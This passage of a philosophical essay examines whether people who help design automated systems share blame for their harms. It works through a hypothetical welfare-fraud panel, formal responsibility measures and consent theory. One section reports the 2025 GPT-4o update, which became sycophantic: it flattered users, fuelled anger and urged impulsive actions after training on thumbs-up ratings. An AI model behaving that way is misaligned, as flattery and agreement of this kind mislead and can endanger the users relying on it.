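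Attention is limited too. A newspaper has one main headline, and a council hearing may last two hours. If the official spends most of the hearing on the panel's vote, the council has less time to ask who knew the error rates. Blame can "shift" in this sense even though nobody's conduct has changed and nobody deserves less blame.

### Harder tracing and better excuses

Even if the six-step argument fails, participation might hurt a harmed user indirectly, for example by making fault harder to trace. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) makes a similar point about people who rely on AI systems to draft messages, organise tasks or give advice. When an outcome depends on such help, it may become unclear how to attribute responsibility among developers, deployers and end-users. That point concerns the use of a finished system, but design can cause the same confusion. If participants put forty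 unsigned notes on a wall and engineers later turn some of them into software, an investigator may be unable to tell whether a bad feature came from a note or from an engineer's reading of it.

The benefits panel's vote is easy to trace because the minutes record it. It is hard to discover who decided not to show the panel the error rates, but the panel did not cause that problem, which would have been just as hard if the city had never invited anyone. With good records, participation could even help an investigator. Ten outsiders who attended the meetings can testify about what the engineers told them, and they do not work for the developer. So participation can make fault harder or easier to trace, depending on the records and on whether anyone asks the participants what they heard.

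Participation also gives developers and deployers a plausible excuse. "Recipients chose this setting themselves" sounds better than "the computer made a mistake" because it is partly true and appeals to respect for people's choices. But an excuse normally works by showing that someone lacked control or knowledge, and the panel's vote doesn't show that the city lacked either. The city could have rejected the result, and it could have asked for the error rates at any time.

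The excuse is sometimes valid, though. A city that asks recipients what could go wrong has taken more care than one that asks nobody, and taking care counts against being at fault. If the panel had seen the error rates and been free to suggest changes, and the city had investigated every danger that members raised, a later accident might be nobody's fault. The city could then defend itself by showing that it had been careful, with the consultation as part of the evidence, and would not need to blame the recipients. The official in the example cannot use this defence, because a consultation that withholds the error rates is poor evidence of care.

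### Losing the standing to complain

The official could reply more subtly that Ana is in no position to complain because she was involved too, without claiming that she is to blame for anything. Philosophers discuss this as a question of standing to blame. Someone who lacks standing has no right to condemn something, even if the condemnation is true and deserved.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen was one of the first to discuss the subject, in *Casting the First Stone* (2006). He begins with a 2003 radio interview in which Zvi Shtauber, then Israel's ambassador to the United Kingdom, granted that Palestinians had some legitimate grievances but said that nothing could justify deliberately targeting innocent civilians. Cohen asks whether the ambassador, speaking for Israel, was the right person to condemn the attacks. He does not argue that they were justified.

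Cohen describes two ways to challenge a critic's standing. One is to say "look who's talking", meaning that the critic has done something similar or worse. The other is to say that he was involved in the act he condemns, for instance because he ordered it, helped with it or left the other person with no reasonable alternative. A critic in that position has to answer for his own part before he can condemn the act. Cohen thought that Israel was open to this second challenge if it had both caused the Palestinians' grievances and denied them effective peaceful means of redress.

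When Ana condemns the city for using the stricter setting, the official replies that she voted for it. This reply has the form of Cohen's second challenge, and it has some merit. If Ana had seen all the figures and argued passionately for the stricter setting, it would be odd for her to denounce the city simply for adopting it, and Carla might fairly expect her to admit her own part first.

But a person's standing to complain depends on the complaint. Ana may also object that the engineers never showed the panel the error rates, or that the city stopped people's payments before a caseworker had looked at their files. She had no part in either decision, so the challenge does not apply to these complaints. It fails entirely against Ben, who opposed even the choice of setting. To use it against Carla, the official would have to say that her old case file had involved her in the city's decision,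 which is absurd. Whether Ana accepted the risk to herself by voting for the setting is a question about consent, which would arise even if nobody doubted her right to speak.

Even when the challenge is weak, it can do damage by pushing a harmed person out of the forum entitled to question the city. For example, Ana might ask at a hearing why the city used a setting with so many false alarms. If the official mentions her vote and a councillor asks why she voted that way, Ana could spend the rest of her time explaining herself. Nobody would have formally excluded her, but she would be giving an account instead of receiving one, and the city would not have answered her question.

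If taking part regularly deprived people of their standing to complain, the wrong people would lose it. Ana and Ben heard what the engineers told the panel and noticed what they left out. Carla keeps her standing because she took no part, but for the same reason she may not know that error rates existed or that she should ask for them. A city could invite its most likely critics onto the panel to avoid difficult questions, and a sensible recipient who foresaw this would stay away.

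There are good replies to the official. Cohen's subject is condemnation, and Ana can ask for an explanation, or for her money back, without condemning anyone. Similarly, a careless driver who crashes into a badly built bridge may be in a poor position to criticize the builders about safety, but she can still ask for the inspection reports. Other people can also ask on Ana's behalf, since Cooper and colleagues allow lawyers, advocacy groups and journalists into the forum. Cooper and colleagues also ask whether an account is owed only to the individuals harmed by an error or to everyone the system put at higher risk. If the city owes an account to every recipient it exposed to the stricter setting, silencing Ana would not remove that duty.

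The official's own standing can also be challenged. A later reply to Cohen, also titled *Casting the first stone*, applies his test to Cohen himself and argues that he had no standing to condemn Israel's condemnation, because his own was ungrounded and motivated by anger. Whether or not that charge is right, someone who questions another person's standing is also passing judgement, so their own standing can be questioned too. If involvement in a decision takes away the right to criticise it, the city has less right to criticise the vote than anyone, because it chose the options, ran the meeting and put the result into effect.

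### Participants and operators

Ana helped choose how the tool would work, but she did not run it. Her position is easy to confuse with that of operators, the people who run an automated system and often get blamed for its failures. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares such operators to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", an operator with limited control over a system absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation.

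One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. The operators shut off emergency pumps because they believed too much water was flowing, when the reactor was losing coolant. News reports blamed human error, but the control room gave the operators misleading information about the water, and managers had ignored a recurring problem with clogged filters.

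In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and Uber's self-driving mode had disabled the car's built-in automatic braking. Within about ten days, the local police chief had said that Uber would probably not be at fault and that the safety driver, whose job was to watch the system and take over in an emergency, might face charges.

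Elish does not claim that these operators were innocent. The ones at Three Mile Island made the accident worse, and the police believed that the Uber driver had been streaming a television show. She objects that the nearest person was blamed out of proportion to their control. She also insists that this is more than ordinary scapegoating, because the system's structure can determine who gets blamed. Regulators certify an aircraft's autopilot as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes badly, as it did on an Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people, the autopilot has still met its standard, so only the pilot can be said to have failed.

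A consultation could produce the same effect. Suppose the city's contract requires the developer to offer two working settings and lets the panel choose between them. After an accident, the developer can show that both settings worked as described, which leaves the panel's choice as the only possible fault under the contract. This extends Elish's idea to a case she does not discuss, and the few famous accidents she examines cannot show how often the effect occurs even among operators.

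Elish's counterexample suggests that participants may be somewhat safer than operators. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses. When a technician typed certain commands too quickly, the machine delivered a dose but displayed an error suggesting it had not, so the technician delivered another. The technicians had contributed to the overdoses, yet they did not become the moral crumple zone. She notes that they could learn of the malfunction only from patients who felt pain. News of the accidents also came out almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Participants are usually far from the scene, and months may pass between their vote and the harm. But if a system acts automatically, there may be no operator nearby to blame, and it would be convenient to blame participants instead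 because their votes are on record.

Operators and participants can be at fault in different ways. An operator deals with one case at a time and can sometimes see that it is going wrong, so her fault usually depends on whether she paid attention and had the time and authority to step in. A participant influences all the cases in advance and normally sees none of them, so her fault depends on whether she was honest, considered the information she had and spoke up about dangers she knew of. The third rule in The Rules makes people responsible for how they knowingly use a computing artifact. That would cover a caseworker who cuts off a family after noticing that the file belongs to someone else, but not Ana, who never used the tool.

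Ana's preferred reform could create a new moral crumple zone. If the city made caseworkers check every flagged file but gave them ninety seconds for each, it could blame them for any mistake they missed. The check might still be worth having, but only if they had enough time to do it properly.

Some people are both operators and participants. In *Co-Constructing Alignment*, Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026) ran workshops in which 12 people discussed how they would like to correct the AI language models they used as research assistants. Their ideas ranged from adjusting a model's behaviour with sliders to deliberately not using it. A correction that affects only the user's own work is part of operating the system. If the developer also trains the next version on that correction, the user has taken part in the design for everyone else, perhaps without realising it. Arzberger and colleagues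 argue that work on aligning AI should treat users as agents and not merely as sources of data, but a user whose corrections go into training without her knowledge is still little more than a source of data.

### The users who rated GPT-4o

This happened on a large scale in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily, a fault known as sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated people's doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after completing its release.

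Users had contributed by rating ChatGPT's answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and by testing the new model before its release. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. For this update, the company added a reward signal based on the thumbs ratings. It later concluded that such ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the problem, and that the changes as a whole had weakened the main signal limiting sycophancy. The users who tested the model, a smaller group, seemed to like it.

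This case is closer to the footnote's worry than that of Tesla's drivers, because the people who shaped the model were among those it could harm. Someone might have approved a few flattering answers in March and received disastrous encouragement in April. Steps 1 and 2 of the argument are fairly convincing here. Together, the ratings did influence the model, even if no single rating made a noticeable difference, and they pushed it towards the feature that caused the trouble.

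Step 3 still fails. A user who gives a thumbs-up is saying that she liked an answer, not that the model should flatter a stranger considering something reckless, and she cannot know how much weight her rating will have relative to other signals. OpenAI set those weights. Its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but its release process had no test for it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the users who tried it had responded well.

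Treating blame as a fixed sum to be divided is even less plausible. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. If OpenAI split the blame equally with everyone whose rating was used in training, its share could be negligible, even though it designed the training, ran the tests and decided to release the model.

OpenAI took responsibility for the sycophancy in GPT‑4o. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and admitted, "We fell short". In its longer account, it called the release "the wrong call" and said that interpreting users' feedback correctly was "ultimately our responsibility". It mentioned users' approval to explain the decision, not to blame them.

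The company was judging its own conduct, and blaming millions of customers would have been bad for business, so its decision not to blame them doesn't prove that it was unusually honest. It also described its findings about the causes as an early assessment. But its view of who was responsible fits the facts it reported. A user could have been at fault for organising thousands of people to approve dangerous answers to try to corrupt the model, but ordinary users just pressed a button because they enjoyed a compliment.

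## Calculating a participant's share of responsibility

The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern devised a measure of responsibility that accounts for how much difference each person made, which an equal split ignores. Others have since built on their measure.

### Counting the changes

The simplest test for a cause is whether the outcome would have happened without it. But if a candidate wins an election 11–0, he would have won without any one vote, so by this test nobody's vote caused his victory. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, ask instead how many other votes would have to change before a given voter became decisive. If five of the other ten voters had switched sides, the result would have been 6–5, and one more switch would have reversed it. Each voter is therefore five changes away from being decisive.

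Chockler and Halpern define a person's degree of responsibility as 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on that person. In an 11–0 election, each voter scores 1/6. In a 6–5 election, each voter on the winning side scores 1, because k is zero. Anyone whose action was not a cause scores 0, including people who voted for the loser. Chockler and Halpern admit that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. The score measures causal responsibility, so a high score does not mean that the person was at fault.

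### Four versions of the panel's vote

The benefits panel voted 8 to 2 for the stricter setting, which needed six votes to pass. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla would have kept their payments under the milder setting. The responsibility scores depend on what the city does with the vote.

If the city ignored an advisory vote and chose the stricter setting for its own reasons, changing any number of votes would not have changed the outcome. All ten participants score 0, and the official who made the choice scores 1.

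If the vote was binding, Ana becomes decisive once two of the other yes voters switch, because exactly six yes votes remain, including hers. So k is 2, and Ana and the other seven yes voters each score 1/3. Ben scores 0, since a yes from him could only have helped the setting pass. The eight scores add up to 8/3, so they cannot be shares of a fixed total. If two of the other yes voters had voted no, making the result 6 to 4, Ana would have scored 1, three times as much for the same vote.

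Now suppose one of the developer's engineers also had to approve the setting, and did. The engineer scores 1, because her refusal alone would have stopped it. Ana still scores 1/3, because she is two changes away from being decisive.

Finally, suppose the setting goes ahead if either the panel or the city's benefits director says yes, and both say yes. The director becomes decisive only if the panel says no, which takes three switched votes, so he scores 1/4. Ana becomes decisive if the director and two other yes voters switch, which is also three changes, so she scores 1/4 too.

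### How the definition of a cause affects the scores

Chockler and Halpern built their measure on a definition of cause that Halpern had written with Judea Pearl and has since revised. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern 2015) compares three versions of the definition. In one example, a man loads a second man's gun, but the second man never fires, and a third man shoots a prisoner dead with his own gun. Under the original definition, loading the unused gun was a cause of the death, because it would have mattered if the second man had fired and the third had not. Under both later versions, it was not a cause.

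An ignored vote is like the unused gun. Suppose an analyst's model allows that the city might have followed the vote and might not have chosen the stricter setting by itself. Under the original definition, which Chockler and Halpern used, Ana then scores 1/5, because her vote would be decisive after those two changes and two switched votes. Both later definitions return her score to 0, which is surely the better answer for someone whose advice had no effect.

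The other scores stay the same under the newest definition. In the binding case, no single yes vote is now a cause, but any three together are, because changing all three would have defeated the setting. *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans* (Alechina, Halpern and Logan, 2017) adapts the measure to this definition. It counts the parts of the smallest cause that includes a person's action, adds the number of things the analyst has to hold fixed, and divides 1 by the total. Ana's vote is one of three parts, so she still scores 1/3. When either the panel or the director can approve the setting, the smallest cause consists of the director's yes and three votes, so everyone in it still scores 1/4.

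Under the older definitions, Ben's score could change if the ballot had a third option. In Halpern's example, a candidate wins an election 17–2. If a third candidate is on the ballot and gets no votes, the two people who backed the loser count as causes of the winner's victory, because enough of the winner's supporters might have switched to the third candidate that one more vote would force a tie. Similarly, if the city had added an option to reject both settings and adopted whichever option got the most votes, Ben's vote for the milder setting would have helped to cause the stricter one's victory. The newest definition avoids this result. But according to *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021), the two later definitions differ in only three of Halpern's examples, as long as parts of causes count as causes.

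The choice of model matters under every version. Suppose the analyst treats the panel's decision as a separate variable that could have gone the other way, instead of deriving it from the individual votes. The director then needs only one change to become decisive, so his score rises from 1/4 to 1/2, while Ana's stays at 1/4. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, considers this dependence an advantage because it makes people argue openly about which model best describes the world. That is reasonable among researchers, but in a dispute between a city and its welfare recipients, the city would probably commission the model.

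The formula is also partly a matter of convention. Halpern calls it "admittedly a naive definition" and suggests that (1/2)^k might fit people's intuitions better in some contexts. Ana's score for the binding vote would then be 1/4 instead of 1/3. She would still score less than the engineer, but because the exact fraction depends on the formula chosen, it would not make sense to tell her that she was "one-third responsible" for what happened to Carla.

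### From responsibility to blame

Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame depends on what a person believed before acting. In their example, only one of ten marksmen in a firing squad has live bullets, and nobody knows which. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death, and the others have 0. But if each marksman thinks he has a one-in-ten chance of having the live bullets, each has a degree of blame of 1/10. To calculate the degree of blame, Chockler and Halpern multiply the person's degree of responsibility in each situation he or she thought possible by how likely he or she thought that situation was, then add up the results.

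In the version where an engineer must approve the panel's choice, suppose everyone correctly foresees the 8 to 2 vote and the engineer's approval, and is unsure only whether honest people will lose their payments. The engineer has seen the test results and thinks this is 80% likely, so her degree of blame is 0.8 × 1, or 0.8. A participant who assumes that caseworkers will catch the false alarms might think it only 10% likely, so her degree of blame would be 0.1 × 1/3, or about 0.03. The engineer's figure is 24 times higher because she thought harm eight times as likely and her responsibility score is three times as high.

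These figures use what people actually believed, so ignorance lowers blame. If the engineer had never run the tests and had put the risk at 10%, her blame would fall to 0.1. Chockler and Halpern recognise this problem and describe a doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. Based on his own beliefs, his blame is 0, but a lawyer could argue that he should have known and checked the patient's blood pressure. Based on the beliefs he would then have had, his blame is high. The calculation works with either set of beliefs, so someone must first decide what the person ought to have known. The engineer would be expected to know the test results, but the participant would not. Even if the participant had put the risk at 80%, her blame would be only about 0.27.

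The engineer can also get a score of 0 while behaving badly. Suppose she knows the setting is dangerous but approves it anyway to save time, because she is certain the panel will vote no. The harm never happens in any situation she thinks possible, so her degree of blame is 0. Most people would say she failed to do her job.

Chockler and Halpern do not offer their measures as a complete account of moral responsibility. The measures leave out, "by design", people's intentions and the alternatives they had. Under their definitions, President Truman was partly responsible and to blame for the deaths in Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but a moral judgment of his decision would also have to consider what else he could have done.

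Several things that matter in the benefits example are missing for the same reason. The developer pays the engineer to look for dangers, and she has a professional duty to report them. Ana has no such duty and perhaps received a gift voucher for attending. If she voted yes because she feared that the benefits office would hold a no against her, she would still score 1/3. McHugh's *Moral Responsibility* (2020) quotes the philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees as saying that degrees of responsibility also depend on initiative, authority, gains and, "perhaps most difficult of all", voluntariness. Some later formal work deals with part of this. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) describes a measure that discounts blameworthiness by the cost of the action, which could make some allowance for a recipient who had a lot to lose.

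### How a vote can lower the director's score

A director who can approve the stricter setting alone, and does, has a responsibility score of 1. Suppose he then sets up a panel that could also approve it alone, and the panel votes 8 to 2 in favour. His score falls to 1/4, although he has the same information and signs the same form. It would fall to 1/6 if a panel of ten voted unanimously, and to 1/51 if a panel of a hundred did so with 51 votes needed. His degree of blame also falls, from 0.8 to 0.2 if he foresees the 8 to 2 vote and thinks harm is 80% likely.

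The panel in this case could not have protected anyone, because the director's yes would have put the setting into effect even if all ten members had voted no. If he had given the panel a veto, so that the setting needed a yes from both, his score would have stayed at 1, because his refusal alone would still have stopped it. A director who wanted a low score would therefore let recipients endorse his decision but not block it.

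This result is less strange if the score measures only how much depended on one person. Chockler and Halpern also propose using it to check whether a machine can survive the failure of a part. A low score is desirable there because it means that no single failure will stop the machine. In the director's case, it means that no single refusal would have prevented the harm. This does not excuse him, and Chockler and Halpern note that American tort law generally does not reduce one wrongdoer's responsibility because another also caused the injury.

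### Rival formal accounts

In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) use game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people do. They say that a person is morally responsible for an outcome if she chose autonomously, her conduct was a causal factor, and she had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise. An action is a causal factor if it is a necessary part of some set of conditions that together were enough for the outcome. Philosophers call this the NESS test, for "necessary element of a sufficient set".

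The director's yes was enough by itself, so it passes the test however many people vote with him. Ana's yes also passes, because it was enough together with any five others, and those five would not have been enough without it. Ben's no does not pass. In the published version, Braham and van Hees use "avoidance potential" to make precise the idea that others could reasonably demand that a person act differently. If Ana felt free to vote no, she seems to meet all three conditions, even though her vote didn't change the result.

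However, Braham and van Hees assume that everyone knows which outcome will follow from each combination of choices, and is uncertain only about what other people will do. Ana did not know the error rates, so their theory does not apply directly to her. It applies more easily to the engineers, who did know them. Braham and van Hees also warn that the answer depends on who is included as a player. If a man promises to water his neighbour's plant and forgets, nobody blames the Queen of England for not watering it, but only because nobody included her in the game. Similarly, an analyst who includes only the ten panel members can find only panel members responsible.

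*Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) objects that Braham and van Hees's version of the NESS test is too simple to handle indirect causation, because they use game theory instead of causal models. This matters for participants, whose influence usually passes through other people's decisions and code before anyone is harmed.

Unlike Chockler and Halpern's method, the one in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) divides a fixed total. It uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing out the result of joint action. The calculation adds people's actual choices one at a time, in random order, and assumes that everyone not yet added does their best to prevent the harm. Each person's share is the average amount by which adding their choice raises the probability of harm.

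In one example, two self-driving cars meet at a snowy junction and crash because neither brakes. Braking would have stopped one car 80% of the time and the other 40%. If both had braked, there would still have been a 12% chance of a crash, so the total responsibility to divide between them is 0.88. The car more likely to stop gets 0.64 and the other gets 0.24.

Applied to the benefits panel, the two methods give very different results:

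| Version of the vote | Ana, by Chockler and Halpern | Ana, by Mu and Najib | Other decision-maker, by Chockler and Halpern | Other decision-maker, by Mu and Najib |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory and ignored | 0 | 0 | Official: 1 | Official: 1 |
| Binding | 1/3 | 1/8 | None | None |
| Binding, but an engineer must also approve | 1/3 | 1/12 | Engineer: 1 | Engineer: 1/3 |
| Either the panel or a director can approve | 1/4 | 1/24 | Director: 1/4 | Director: 2/3 |

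The methods even disagree about whether the engineer or the director is more responsible. Chockler and Halpern's score is higher for the engineer, who could have stopped the setting on their own, while Mu and Najib's is higher for the director, who could have imposed it on their own. Both scores could be useful to an investigator who wants to know who could have prevented the harm and who could have caused it without help.

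Mu and Najib's method reduces the problem with the director's score but does not remove it, since creating the panel still lowers his share from 1 to 2/3. Their fixed total also does not show that blame is a fixed sum, because they are dividing an increase in the probability of harm and say they are not trying to formalise moral responsibility. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* mentions another objection to the Shapley value, that people who contribute more to a shared task may get more of the blame. A panel member who read every document and persuaded three others to vote with her could get a larger share than one who voted yes without listening, even if only she had tried to find out whether the setting was safe.

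## Whether having a say means accepting the risk

The city would not need to calculate Ana's share of responsibility if it could show that she had accepted the risk. People can be blameless and still have nothing to complain about. Someone who buys a losing lottery ticket has done no wrong, but nobody owes her a refund. The official could say something similar about Ana, who knew that some honest people would lose their payments, voted for the setting anyway, and turned out to be one of them.

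### Four things a participant can agree to

Simons (2026), in *A New Framework for Understanding Consent in Tort Law*, argues that disputes about consent in the law of injuries arise partly because people fail to distinguish between categories of consent. The phrase "accepting the result" also blurs these distinctions when applied to participants in design. A participant may agree to take part, to a design choice, to a known risk, or to give up her claims if she is harmed, and she can agree to any of the first three without agreeing to the next.

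Ben agreed to take part but voted against the stricter setting. Ana agreed to the setting, but people can agree to a design without knowing its risks. If the city had told the panel only that the stricter setting caught more fraud, she might have voted for it without knowing it could hurt her. She did know that false alarms would rise, but not how common they would be. According to Simons (2002), in *Reflections on Assumption of Risk*, American courts came to require that an injured person had known of the specific risk before they would refuse compensation on the ground that the person had accepted it. Ana's vague knowledge of the false alarms might not have met that requirement.

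Someone who accepts a known risk may still have a claim if it harms her. Sugarman (1997), in *Assumption of Risk*, imagines a plastic surgeon who warns a patient that she might operate carelessly and leave his face distorted. He trusts her and says he will take the chance. If she does operate carelessly, he can still sue, because he accepted the danger to his face without agreeing to bear the losses from her negligence. To do that, he would have had to sign an agreement not to sue, in a place where such agreements are valid. Ana could likewise have studied every error rate and voted yes, while expecting the city to repay anyone it wrongly cut off.

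Dorfman (2014), in *Assumption of Risk, After All*, argues that accepting a danger sometimes means giving up a claim. He describes a marathon whose organisers carelessly go ahead during a heat wave. An Olympic runner who fully understands the danger decides to run and collapses. Dorfman thinks she released the organisers from their duty to protect her by knowingly putting up with their carelessness, so she was harmed but not wronged.

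Both examples are persuasive, probably because the patient and the runner knew different things. The patient knew that surgeons sometimes make mistakes but trusted his own to be careful, while the runner knew that the organisers had already failed to be careful. Ana was closer to the patient. She knew that the tool would make mistakes, but she didn't know that the engineers had error rates they were not showing her. Even if she had given up her own claims, she could not have given up Carla's.

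### Scanlon's hazardous waste

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon offers the best-known account of when a person's choice removes their grounds for complaint. In *The Significance of Choice*, lectures he gave at Oxford in 1986, he imagines town officials who must move hazardous waste from an illegal dump before it seeps into the water supply. Moving it will release some dangerous chemicals, however careful they are. They fence off the old and new sites, put up signs, wet the waste down, cover the trucks, and warn people to stay indoors.

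Two people still suffer lung damage. Voorhoeve, in *Scanlon on Substantive Responsibility*, calls them Walker and Curious. Walker never hears the warnings and goes out for his usual walk. Curious hears them but wants to see the work, so she slips past the guards and climbs the fence.

Scanlon stipulates that the officials did everything anyone could reasonably expect, so neither victim can complain, but the reasons seem to differ. Walker has no complaint because reaching every resident would have been too great a burden. Curious knew the risk, and it is natural to think that she gave up her right to complain when she climbed the fence. Scanlon calls this the forfeiture view, which holds that people who knowingly pass up a chance to avoid an outcome cannot complain about it. Their choice need not be foolish. Scanlon adds a resident who decides, after careful thought, that at her age and in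 her condition an outdoor project is worth more to her than avoiding the risk. On this view, she forfeits her complaint as fully as Curious does.

Scanlon rejects this view and proposes that having a choice matters because it is valuable to the person who has it. People usually want to order their own meals because they know what they like. They may want to choose a present for a spouse because the choice expresses something, or resent having others choose for them because it suggests they are incompetent. But nobody values an opportunity to breathe toxic chemicals. A warning about the waste is valuable only because it helps people stay safe, as the fence does. On this value-of-choice view, Curious has no complaint because the officials gave her good conditions in which to choose and did enough to protect her, not because her decision to climb the fence itself removes her complaint.

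To support this, Scanlon describes a man who hears the warning, forgets it, and is exercising in his yard when the trucks go by. The man never decided to take a risk, but Scanlon thinks he has no more complaint than Curious. Scanlon's later essay *Responsibility and the Value of Choice* (2013) gives a more everyday example. A gym that is closing tells its members to empty their lockers by 1 April, and a member who means to collect his shoes forgets. The owners may give the shoes away because he had a choice about whether to collect them, even though he never decided to leave them.

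Although the two views agree about Curious, they can disagree when officials do less. Suppose the town had put up signs but saved money by leaving out the fence. Curious would have walked in just as voluntarily, so on the forfeiture view she would still have no complaint. Scanlon could say she has one, if a fence would have been cheap and would probably have stopped her. People know they sometimes choose badly, and he thinks they can reasonably want some protection from their own mistakes.

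### Objections to Scanlon's view

Voorhoeve tests both views by making the officials choose between two warnings. A standard warning would reach everyone, but it would arouse Curious's interest and she would develop severe emphysema. A more vivid warning would frighten even Curious into staying at home, but it would cost more, so it would not reach Walker, who would become just as ill. Most people would probably prefer the standard warning, because it would give Curious a chance to avoid the harm, while the vivid one would give Walker none.

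Voorhoeve argues that Scanlon cannot explain this preference. If a warning is valuable only as protection, this one was worthless to Curious, who would have been safer without it. Scanlon answers that warnings are valuable to people in general. But the officials in Voorhoeve's example can predict that one resident will react as Curious does, even if they don't know which one, and Voorhoeve sees no good reason for them to ignore this.

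The forfeiture view can explain the preference for the standard warning, because only Walker could complain about becoming ill. But Voorhoeve rejects that view too, because it gives too little weight to protecting people from their own unwise choices. Suppose the officials could instead cover the excavation, so that fewer particles escape and there is nothing for Curious to see. She would stay at home, while Walker, still unwarned, would have a cough for a week. On the forfeiture view, the officials should still choose the standard warning, even though Curious would then get emphysema, which Voorhoeve finds unacceptable. He proposes judging informed and capable people's situations by what they could achieve through their choices and how likely they are to choose badly. If someone could not reasonably have been expected to avoid a harm, he would consider only the result.

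In *Substantive Responsibility and the Causal Thesis*, Stemplowska doubts that Curious had a good enough chance to avoid the harm. She compares the warning to a vaccine that protects everyone from a disease but causes fatal suicidal thoughts in 5% of people. Those people would have a complaint, even if nobody could have identified them beforehand. She also points out that, for Scanlon, someone who has no complaint about an injury can still have a claim to help with it. Curious may have to accept that the officials did enough and still be entitled to medical treatment.

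Olsaretti (2013) makes a different criticism in *Scanlon on Responsibility and the Value of Choice*. She argues that Scanlon's account, in its most distinctive form, is at best incomplete and can justify leaving people with some kinds of burden but not others. If he extends it to cover more kinds, it may no longer differ from a plausible version of the forfeiture view. Scanlon published a reply, but even if Olsaretti were right, it would make little difference to how we judge consultations. A plausible forfeiture view would also require decent information and a real opportunity to avoid the harm, so its defenders could object to most of the same consultations as Scanlon.

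### Whether Ana could have avoided the harm

The city can't use the forfeiture view against Carla, who had no choice to make, or Ben, who chose the milder setting. Ana knowingly passed up a chance to vote for that setting, not a chance to keep her money, so the view only seems to work against her. If she had voted no, the panel would still have approved the stricter setting by 7 to 3, and the tool would still have stopped her payments. Curious, unlike Ana, could have stayed safe by staying at home.

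On Scanlon's view, too, the vote does little to weaken Ana's complaint. One vote in ten gave her a small chance of influencing the policy but very little protection against a false alarm. A letter warning her before the payments stopped, with time to correct the mistake, would have protected her much better. Ben and Carla needed the same letter, so if the city didn't send one, all three have much the same complaint about how it treated them. Voorhoeve's test leads to a similar result. Nobody could reasonably expect Ana to avoid the harm by voting differently, so what counts is that she lost her benefits.

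The vote could still have been worth having. Inviting recipients to help make a decision treats them as competent people, which is one of Scanlon's reasons for valuing choice. But he also observes that people generally care much more about choosing how they themselves live than how others live. The panel gave Ana a say in everybody's payments but almost no control over her own.

### Assumption of risk and its critics

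The official's reply relies on what lawyers call assumption of risk, the idea that people cannot complain about a harm they willingly exposed themselves to. Dorfman thinks ordinary morality relies on this idea all the time. In one of his examples, a citizen votes for a talented but unreliable politician, who then introduces an immigration policy that the citizen considers unjust. Dorfman says the citizen cannot complain. This is the closest of his examples to Ana's case, and it is not very convincing. The citizen may regret her vote, but she voted for a candidate and not for that policy, and politicians have to answer to their own supporters too.

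Many tort theorists distrust the idea because it focuses on the injured person, when the important question is what the other side did. Sugarman discusses a famous 1929 New York case about the Flopper, a moving belt at a Coney Island amusement park that made people fall over. A young man fell and broke his kneecap. Judge Benjamin Cardozo ruled against him, writing that "the timorous may stay at home". Sugarman agrees that the man should have lost, but only because the park had not been careless. The patient with the distorted face also knowingly took a risk, but he should win.

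The same reasoning makes the defence of assumption of risk look unnecessary. In *Assumption of Risk*, James (1968) recalls an argument Francis Bohlen made more than sixty years earlier. If a defendant was entitled to expose someone to a risk, and that person reasonably accepted it, the defendant broke no duty and needs no special defence. If the person took the risk unreasonably, the law can treat that as carelessness. By this reasoning, the city should first have to show that it was entitled to run the tool as it did. If it was, it may not need to mention Ana's vote.

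The idea also has a bad history. In a Massachusetts case from 1900, a worker named Lamson told his employer that a hatchet rack was dangerous, and the employer replied that he could use it or leave. Lamson kept working there, a hatchet fell on him, and the court refused him compensation because he had chosen to stay. Critics say decisions like this excused employers by treating workers as having chosen freely when they had very little choice.

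Dorfman wants to keep assumption of risk but agrees that Lamson should not have lost. In his version, people take over responsibility for a risk only if they choose it consciously and under fair conditions. He shares Scanlon's concern with conditions but thinks Scanlon is wrong to treat the choice itself as unnecessary. On Dorfman's view, the man who forgot the warning about the waste may have been careless, but he did not accept the risk. This seems right as a point about acceptance. A panel member who misses the meeting about error rates may be at fault for missing it, but the city can't say that she agreed to those rates.

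### Choices people really made

A defender of forfeiture could object more broadly that Scanlon gives too much weight to people's circumstances and too little to what they decide. Suppose Ana had seen all the figures, understood that she might be flagged herself, and still thought the stricter setting was worth it. Saying that only the conditions under which she chose matter seems to treat her decision as something that merely happened to her.

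Scanlon leaves room for such decisions, and would hold her to the result if the conditions were good. When the stakes are very high, as in marriage or giving away a large amount of property, he accepts that only explicit and conscious agreement may be enough, because anything less would leave people too exposed. He also allows institutions to have rules under which a particular choice gives up a particular right, provided that the rule itself is justified. That justification has to include the conditions in which people choose.

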